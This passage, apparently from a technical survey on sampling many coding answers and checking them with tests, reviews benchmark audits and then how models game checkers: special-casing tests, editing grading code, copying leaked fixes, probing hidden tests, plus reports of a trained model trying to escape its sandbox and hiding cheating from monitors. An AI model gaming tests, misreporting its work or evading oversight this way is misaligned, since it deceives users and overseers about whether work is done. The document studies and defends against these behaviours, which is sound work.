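A specification covers every input a program might receive, but a test suite checks only a few of them. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If a wrong program fails on 1% of inputs, ten random tests miss the mistake 90% of the time, and 300 random tests miss it 5% of the time. If it fails on one input in a million, even 10,000 random tests miss it 99% of the time. People who write tests therefore choose inputs where they expect trouble, such as empty lists, but they can't foresee every mistake. Some requirements, such as speed or security, may have no tests at all.

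### From hand checks to larger test suites

For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues checked 50 passing programs by hand for each row of the table. Their check also covered APPS and the original version of CodeContests.

| Data set | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

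These figures are shares of the accepted programs, not values of f. The number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. APPS had almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, yet its accepted programs were wrong twice as often, perhaps partly because its problems are harder.

Li and colleagues added tests to CodeContests by altering existing inputs, for example swapping characters in a string. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it, and they dropped problems that still had too few tests. The 4% in the last row is two programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

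Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built HumanEval+ in much the same way, raising the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. ChatGPT read each reference solution and suggested about 30 inputs. A program then generated 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or deleting an item from a list. The expected outputs came from running the reference solution.

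One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order in the original tests, but the program failed an added test with the numbers 6, 8 and 1.

With one answer per task, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the extended ones. For CodeGen-2B, a much weaker model, the score fell by 3.3 points with one sample per task, but the share of tasks on which at least one of 100 samples passed fell by 11 points, from 66.8% to 55.8%. So on about 11% of tasks, at least one of the 100 programs passed the original tests but none was correct, and selection with those tests was bound to fail. For ChatGPT, the loss shrank from 6.9 points with one sample to 2.9 with 100, because most batches also contained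 a correct program.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per task that caught almost as many wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller set. The most useful way to choose the tests was to check which ones caught wrong programs written by other models.

The EvalPlus paper also reports mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original reference solutions. One solution, a date checker, rejected December 31 because it lacked a pair of brackets.

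### Deliberately wrong patches

In repositories, a patch can go wrong in many more ways than a short function can. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first published in June and revised in November, measured how many SWE-bench Verified tasks accept a patch that a model wrote to be wrong. The audit works in four steps:

1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which is the patch the project's developers merged. It writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.
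2. The benchmark's own software runs the tests on the patches that the attacker rates as likely to pass.
3. A text comparison removes passing patches that match the reference fix.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counts as an exploit only if its result differs from that of the reference fix on at least one of them.

As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). One exploit returned the fixed value `b'memoryview'`, and another set encryption options only for the exact file names in the test. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8% of tasks. Altogether, 35 tasks had an exploit in at least one run.

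The comparison with the reference fix is necessary because a model asked for a wrong patch may write the right one. On three tasks, the only passing patches from Sonnet 4 were copies of the reference fix, and counting them would have raised its rate to 28.6%. When Rajan hid the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches were still that fix. If a bug has a short fix, making that fix is often the simplest way to pass the tests, though the model may also have memorized some of these fixes.

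But a patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong. The two behaved differently on an input described in the issue for only 8.2% of tasks with Sonnet 4 and 21.8% with Sonnet 5.5. The attacker was also helped by seeing part of the reference fix, without which Sonnet 5.5's rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. A person read the passing patches from Sonnet 4, but nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference.

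These percentages count tasks for which a model that was trying to cheat found at least one exploit. They don't measure f, which is the share of a model's ordinary wrong attempts that pass. A task can accept a patch that returns a fixed value and still have an f near zero, because a model trying to fix the bug almost never writes such a patch. An attacker with three tries can also miss a common mistake that passes the tests.

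Rajan examined 134 public submissions to the benchmark to see whether they passed exploitable tasks more often. Their pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass in general. After Rajan adjusted for that and pooled the three attacks, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014).

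### Wrong fixes among ordinary passing patches

Patches from agents that were trying to solve the task are more relevant to sampling. SWE-smith's public collection contains 5,016 trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. It includes only trajectories whose patch passed the tests, and it was used to train another coding agent. Rajan compared 873 of these patches, one per task, with the reference fixes and found that 169 (19.4%) gave a different result on an input described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, 91 to be harmless variations and 18 to be unclear.

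The first model marked 60 of the 873 passing patches as wrong, or 6.9%. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of a library's 589 lexers, the modules that split source code into tokens. Another removed security checks from a login service. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough. No human labeled any of these cases. The sample left out patches identical to the reference fix, about 7% of those extracted, so the share among all passing patches is probably slightly lower. The same method gave 5.4% for trajectories from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer collection from Nvidia.

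In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security vulnerabilities, human experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. They reviewed only patches on which two model judges disagreed strongly, so they may have missed other incomplete ones.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, based on an audit of 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. For each attempt, a model lists the requirements in the task description and writes tests for those the patch may violate. An attempt counts as refuted if it fails a test that the reference fix passes and a second model agrees that the description requires the tested behavior.

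One task asked for a way to assign values to an array in steps, including backwards. `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the array `a`. A passing patch changed the array while reading from it, so 1, 2, 3 would become 1, 2, 1. The official tests only copied values from a separate array.

Yao, Wang and colleagues refuted 34.4% of the passing attempts. The last column below gives an estimate of f, which is the number of refuted attempts divided by the number of all wrong attempts, counting every failed attempt as wrong. SWE-Bench Pro contains longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and the other three benchmarks use tests written specifically for them.

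| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Refuted share of passed | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of accepted patches that were refuted varies sevenfold, but f, the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, is about the same everywhere. SWE-bench Verified looks much better mainly because the agents solved most of its tasks, so there were few wrong patches to accept. An f of 25% would limit the chance of success to 80% on a task the model solves half the time, and to 4% on one it solves once in a hundred tries. The values of f are averages, though, and probably combine well-tested tasks with badly tested ones.

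### Which differences count as errors

These estimates depend heavily on what counts as a mistake. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from the five top-scoring models on a later version of DeepSWE, leaving out tasks with known flaws. On a stated requirement, 40% of the patches gave a different result from the reference, which is close to the 43.5% that Yao, Wang and colleagues refuted. But two models both judged only 47 patches wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed just 12 of those, or 0.9% of the total.

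Rajan calls the 12 a lower bound. If only 0.9% of the passing DeepSWE attempts in the table were wrong, f would be about 0.8% instead of 27%. That would raise the ceiling on a task with a 1% success rate from 4% to 57%.

The evidence from human reviewers is mixed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced a way to generate tests on which a patch and the reference fix behave differently. Yao, Wang and colleagues report that manual review confirmed only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect and could not settle most of the others. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), two of the authors checked 66 patches that their added tests had newly rejected and found all 66 invalid.

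Part of the difficulty is that task descriptions leave out requirements that may be obvious to the person who wrote the task but impossible for a reader to infer. If the description doesn't state a requirement and most models ignore it, Yao, Wang and colleagues treat the description as incomplete and don't refute the patch. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have incomplete descriptions. The rule can also excuse a real mistake if most models make it.

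### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Project maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review patches without knowing who wrote them. The set included 265 AI patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, written by five models, and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for that rate, METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

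This doesn't mean that half of them were wrong. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the issue or breaking other code, but others only for poor style or ignoring project conventions. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Merged patches can also be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower, and nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs their tests didn't cover.

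### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked for behavior the description never mentioned in 18.8%. The remaining flawed tasks had other problems.

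One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a developer's patch that fixed three bugs.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. Still, the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, more than the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated for the full set. METR found this error much less often in a small check, with maintainers approving a failing patch for only one of 27 issues. METR's patches came from a broader range of tasks and from several weaker models, whose failing patches are more likely to be wrong.

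OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review assisted by AI agents found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, engineers found 249, and the company's overall estimate is about 30%. That estimate covers both kinds of error, including tests that accept incomplete work. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

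Tests that are too strict lower the true-acceptance rate t. Suppose half of a model's patches fix the `get_annotation` issue, but only one correct patch in 200 uses that name. Ten samples would include a correct patch 99.9% of the time, but even 300 samples would have only a 53% chance of including a correct patch that passes. If one in 200 wrong patches also passed, an accepted patch would be no more likely to be correct than one picked at random. When the tests require fixes for bugs that the description doesn't mention, t can be so close to zero that more samples won't help.

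A low pass rate can therefore mean either that the model rarely solves the task or that the tests reject most of its correct solutions. More than half of the difficult tasks in OpenAI's first audit had tests with this flaw. When the first few dozen samples fail, reading some of the rejected answers can help show which explanation is right before anyone draws hundreds more.

Strict tests can also select for solutions that rely on memorized details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to pass from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the description didn't mention, from a later version of the software.

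### Repairing a benchmark

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and removed 89. They hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on the review. If a test checked something the instructions left out, the engineers added the requirement without revealing the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then solved the task from the new text. The repair stayed only if that solution passed the tests.

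One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name `Sample`, but the old instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. The engineers repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, including 18 that every system tried had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

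Most of this work dealt with tests and grading software that rejected correct solutions. The engineers did not write new tests, so they removed 33 tasks whose tests were too weak and repaired only one. In one removed task, an agent was supposed to add a cache, but a cache that never stored anything passed the tests.

Many of the repaired tasks still have weak tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of these tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and found exploits for 23. One exploit was presented as a query rewriter but contained only a table of the 16 tested queries. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but its correctness remained unclear. A score of 99.4% therefore shows that almost all the tasks can be passed, but doesn't establish that almost all the passing patches are correct. DeepSWE did better, with exploits found for 9 of 112 tasks.

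### Checking the new tests

Language models can write the missing tests, but those tests are often wrong. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some imported a file from the wrong place, and one checked for the opposite of the documented behavior.

A model's judgment that a test works needs to be checked by running the test. Rajan did this for 61 verdicts in which a model judge had said a test blocked an exploit, and only 31 were correct. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in 16 it passed on both the fix and the exploit, so it blocked nothing. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

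A new test can be checked by running it on both the reference fix, where it should pass, and the wrong patch, where it should fail. Using this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-smith data and for all 23 exploitable tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

A test that meets this standard for one pair of patches may still give the wrong result for others. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore runs each test suite on several correct and incorrect patches per task, across 619 tasks. Rajan cites its finding that only 9.21% of model-written suites both accept the correct patches and reject the incorrect ones.

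It also helps to write tests after seeing actual attempts. *SWE-ABS* (2026) writes them beforehand, using the reference fix and deliberately altered versions of it. On SWE-bench Verified, its tests rejected at least one previously passing patch for 251 of 500 tasks, at a cost of about $5 for each of those 251. But on three newer benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack's full audit had refuted. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on the others, caught 72.4%. However, the full audit had cleared about half of the attempts that the cheaper version refuted, often because the task description was ambiguous.

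Another way to test a checker is to alter correct answers, as Ray did. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in 780 ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the official grading programs on the results. Five programs accepted clearly wrong outputs. One gave full marks even when the answers were replaced with missing values, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum in each table.

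Most of these methods need a reference solution, which a user with a new bug doesn't have. The user can still confirm that a test fails on the original code, but can't confirm that a correct patch would pass it, so somebody has to check the test's expected result against the specification.

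## How models game checkers and how checkers are hardened

Many of the wrong patches in the previous section came from agents that tried to fix the bug and happened to pass weak tests. A model can also game the checker, which means exploiting it to get an answer accepted instead of doing the task. Wrong answers accepted this way also count towards the false-acceptance rate f. But how much a model games the checker depends on its training, the prompt and the files it can access, so f can change a lot even when the tests stay the same.

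*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, attributes ordinary false acceptances to gaps in the tests, while gaming requires an agent that actively exploits a weakness. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) count a case as a violation only if the record of an agent's work shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. In one violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant that made its own result start with the same six. Another agent put the tests it had to write in the wrong file and passed anyway. Luo and colleagues attributed that pass to the grader because they found no sign of deliberate exploitation.

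### Gaming and the number of samples

If a model solves a task in 1% of samples and games the checker in another 1%, half of the answers the checker accepts are wrong. Drawing more samples cannot raise the chance that an accepted answer is correct above 50%. If p is the share of all samples that solve the task and g is the share that successfully game the checker, the precision ceiling is p/(p + g), assuming the checker makes no other errors.

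When samples are independent, the model writes each one without seeing the checker's verdicts on the others. It is therefore as likely to game the checker in the 300th sample as in the first, and a larger batch doesn't make any particular exploit more likely in a given sample.

Gaming, like other false acceptances, matters on hard tasks even when it is rare. If g is 0.1% and the model can't solve the task at all, every accepted answer is gamed. The chance of accepting at least one is 1% with ten samples and 26% with 300.

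Selecting the highest score can make checker gaming much worse, as it does with a flawed reward model. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked early versions of their own benchmark's checkers. One attack seemed to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution, because it returned stored results for inputs it had already seen. If 1% of programs use such a trick and always appear faster than the rest, selection picks one of them in 95% of batches of 300.

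### Three kinds of gaming

Coding agents mostly game checkers in one of these ways:

- **Special-casing the tests.** The program recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but doesn't work on other inputs.
- **Altering the grading.** The agent edits the tests, changes how the grader compares or times results, or interferes with the recorded score.
- **Finding a leaked solution.** The agent copies the answer from the project's version history, the internet or a file that the grader left readable.

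Unlike the other two, a leaked solution is often correct. Copying the developers' fix raises the measured success rate p, not f. But a user with a new bug has no fix to copy, so coverage measured on a benchmark with leaked solutions will be higher than coverage in real work.

### How often models game checkers

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming on tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. They had a language model alter the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems to conflict with the task descriptions. Each task had one version with a single wrong expected output and another with two tests that contradicted each other. They instructed the agent to stop and report such flaws, so every pass violated the instructions.

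GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with one wrong output and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong output. On the contradictory repository tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as objects that compared equal to any expected value.

These figures are more relevant to tasks the model can't solve, where a user may be tempted to keep drawing samples. They don't estimate g on ordinary tasks, which a model can also pass honestly. Models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than the impossible versions of hard ones, perhaps because gaming a complex project also requires understanding it.

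Gaming has made some capability measurements of newer models unreliable. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted gamed attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected gaming more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

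Luo and colleagues used language-model judges to review 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. To check the method first, two of the researchers independently labeled 39 attempts. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same label to all 31. The table shows results for SWE-Bench Pro. A task counts as gamed if at least one of the model's passing attempts was a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Gamed |
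|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The newest models' gaming rate dropped mainly because agents no longer copied fixes from version history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because the test setups differed in whether agents could reach the history and the internet. Fable 5.1 also failed 13 of the 49 tasks, 12 of which Fable 5 had gamed. But Fable 5 still gamed 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed, so the failed tasks explain only a small part of the difference.

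How often models cheat depends heavily on the opportunity. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks, cheating rates were only 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.5% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. An audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also pointed to leaked solutions on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access.

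In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI thinks a developer's training methods substantially influence it.

### When an agent sees the verdicts

An agent that submits an answer, reads the verdict and tries again can search for an exploit, which independent sampling does not allow. Zhong and colleagues found that, averaged over all their models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the gaming rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

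Verdicts can also reveal information about the tests. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. A user who draws independent samples can avoid this by running the tests only after the model has finished and never showing it the results.

### Training on a reward that models can game

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more frequent, and the checker gives correct and gamed answers the same reward. On a task where 1% of samples are correct and 1% are gamed, training might raise both rates to 10%. The ceiling would still be 50%, because half of the passing samples would be gamed. But on a task the model never solves, every reward goes to gaming. Gaming learned on some tasks can also spread to others, because a trick such as searching the version history works on many tasks, while a correct fix works on only one.

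Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at the AI company Poolside. One weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard, while other benchmarks showed no such rise. The agent had been finding reference solutions in the version history. After the company fixed this, the researchers found further gaming.

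*The Verification Horizon* compares training with and without a monitor. The monitor recorded the commands, file access and network use in each attempt and reduced the reward when it detected a shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
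|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor has more total passes, but about two in five of them came from a flagged shortcut. Its share of passes without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training. The comparison uses the same monitor to identify clean passes, so a model that had learned to use shortcuts the monitor didn't recognize would look honest.

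Leading developers also find such problems in their own training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of gaming. For example, the model had learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its production training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them. That figure counts environments rather than attempts and includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so it is not a gaming rate.

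Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models could game. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Training on a reward that can be gamed can therefore cause misbehavior well beyond the tasks with that flaw.

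### When a leaky reward does little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found almost no damage in a different setting. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP and fixed the main analyses in advance. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used the roughly 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was identical.

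On new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points better, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest difference that would count as negligible. But the original tests had inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest had failed because of quirks in the tests.

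The models do not seem to have learned to exploit the tests. Wrong programs passed about as often in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Results were similar for two other small models, and passes by wrong programs did not increase when training continued to twice as many steps.

The experiment therefore concerns ordinary false acceptances rather than deliberate gaming. The models wrote short functions that read like honest attempts, and they could not search files or the internet as an agent could. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The share of wrong answers a reward accepts also matters. The format check that did so much damage in Hou's experiment accepted about 93% of wrong answers, while MBPP's tests probably reject most wrong programs.

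Nor does the result make the original tests safe for selection, which depends on a single choice.

### Instructions and a way to stop

A clear instruction sometimes prevents most gaming. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of tasks under a loose prompt. A strict prompt, which told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests, reduced this to 1%. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still gamed 33%. On the repository tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

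Telling a model not to cheat can have no effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model gamed 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. When asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, it gamed 95%.

Letting the agent end the session and ask for human help worked better for some models in *ImpossibleBench*. It lowered the gaming rate on the contradictory repository tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. With best-of-N, if the agent stops to report faulty tests in many of the first samples, the user should also check the tests before drawing more.

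### Hidden tests and isolated grading

A model can't special-case a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming on the impossible repository tasks fell almost to zero. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell too, because the agents could no longer use the tests to check their work. Read-only access restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still game them in other ways.

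*Multi-step SWE* combines the two approaches. Many of its tasks give the agent public checks to run while it works but grade the result mostly on different, hidden cases. Hiding cases mainly guards against gaming, and the tests can still miss ordinary mistakes.

Isolation protects the grading from the submitted code. The grader runs in a separate environment, rebuilds the program from its source code and keeps the expected outputs where the submitted code can't read them. The benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* also runs submitted code without permission to change the recorded score, and slightly alters the inputs of each timed call so that the code can't reuse stored results. Its developers added many of these protections only after an attack had succeeded.

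The agent's workspace also needs isolation to keep solutions out of reach. The setup in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* removes the version history while the agent works and blocks several GitHub addresses. The center warns that stronger models may still find other ways around the task.

Blocking particular addresses often isn't enough. Luo and colleagues studied a task that asked for a digital description of an industrial robot. Three models had each downloaded an existing description from different places, so the researchers had to cut off the internet entirely. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one attempt passed, by Fable 5, which showed that the earlier passes had made the task look much easier than it was.

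A repair also needs testing with new attempts. In another of their cases, an agent had read protected material in the version history. The first repair blocked that route, so replaying the recorded commands no longer worked. But a copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it.

Isolation can also make gaming less rewarding without stopping agents from trying it. Before analyzing its training data, the Qwen team removed later changes from the version history and disabled internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still searched the history in 21% of attempts and tampered with the grading software in 8%. These attempts passed less often than average, though this may be partly because agents tried such things on harder tasks. Agents found material containing the solution in only 4% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall.

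### Reviewing the whole trajectory

A reviewer can read the record of an agent's work to see how it reached its final answer, which the answer alone may not show. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as reviewers on attempts known to have gamed the tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the LiveCodeBench problems. On the repository tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some agents had justified following a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this excuse.

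Catching only some gamed answers still helps. If a model solves the task in 1% of samples and games the checker in another 1%, a reviewer that catches 60% of the gamed answers raises the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy from 50% to 71%, and one that catches 90% raises it to 91%, assuming the reviewer never rejects an honest answer. Only answers the checker accepts need review, and a batch of 300 would contain about six, so a person could read them all.

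Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's tests, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Rogero also cites research in which penalizing suspicious reasoning during training taught models to hide that reasoning while they continued to cheat.

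Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer.

### Repeated attack and repair

Developers can look for weaknesses in a checker before a model exploits them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks. The models found exploits for 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the checkers' code. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found exploits for 47 of 89 tasks.

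Their hardening method starts by moving the checker into a separate environment, then repeats these steps up to 15 times:

1. An attacking model reads the checker's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A second model examines any successful attack and proposes a repair to the checker or to the list of files it receives.
3. A review rejects repairs that change what the task requires. Known honest solutions must still pass, and so must a new honest attempt.
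4. If the repair survives, the attacker starts again on the new version.

GPT-5.6-Luna did this work on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows how often individual attempts by Claude Opus 5 succeeded.

| Attempt | Original | Separate checker | After full hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
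| Cheating, with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the checker stopped most of the published exploits but barely helped against an attacker that could read the checker's code. The repairs helped more against that attacker, but progress slowed. Its success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five.

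Without the safeguards for honest solutions, the repairs blocked slightly more attacks, but the rate of honest success fell to 71.2%. In best-of-N, such repairs would lower the true-acceptance rate t, possibly to zero on some tasks.

The method worked less consistently on other benchmarks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, which require faster GPU programs, Claude Opus 5's success without hints fell from 93.1% to zero, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it could read the checker's code. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks, its success without hints fell less, from 90.1% to 35.1%.

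Like the results of Rajan's attacks, these percentages aren't estimates of g for a model that tries to do the task. They also average over very different tasks. The 12.1% on Terminal-Bench is 37 successes in 306 attempts, and all 37 were on 18 of the 102 tasks. About two in three attacks on those 18 tasks still worked, while all three attacks on each of the other 84 failed. Three attempts are too few to rule out rare exploits, however. If 1% of attacks on a task succeed, three attacks will all fail 97% of the time.

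## Deciding how many samples to draw

Before sampling, a user doesn't know the success rate p, the true-acceptance rate t or the false-acceptance rate f. The user can estimate all three from a small labeled pilot, usually well enough to choose N. Confirming that f is low enough for hundreds of samples, however, takes far more labels.

### Planning from a pilot

1. Choose tasks that resemble the ones to come, and draw 8 to 64 answers to each from the model that will do the work.
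2. Run the scorer on every answer, and label each answer as correct or wrong by a more reliable method.
3. Estimate how p, t and f vary from task to task.
4. For each possible N, apply the success formula to every pilot task and average the results. The precision ceilings show which tasks need a better scorer instead of more samples.
5. Choose the N with the best predicted result for the money.

The third step needs some care because a task with no correct answers out of 32 may have a success rate of zero or several percent. Iyengar handles this by combining each task's count of correct answers with the pattern across all pilot tasks. For example, if that pattern fits a beta distribution (a standard curve for rates between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, its mean is 20% and many values are near zero. The estimate for a task with k correct answers out of 32 is then (0.2 + k)/33, or 0.6%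 if k is zero.

The forecast also has to keep each task's rates together, because a judge may be more lenient on some tasks than on others. Extra judge calls on GPQA produced a gain of 4.8 points. A forecast using error rates averaged across all tasks predicted 10.0 points, while one using each pilot task's own rates predicted 4.6.

### How well planning works

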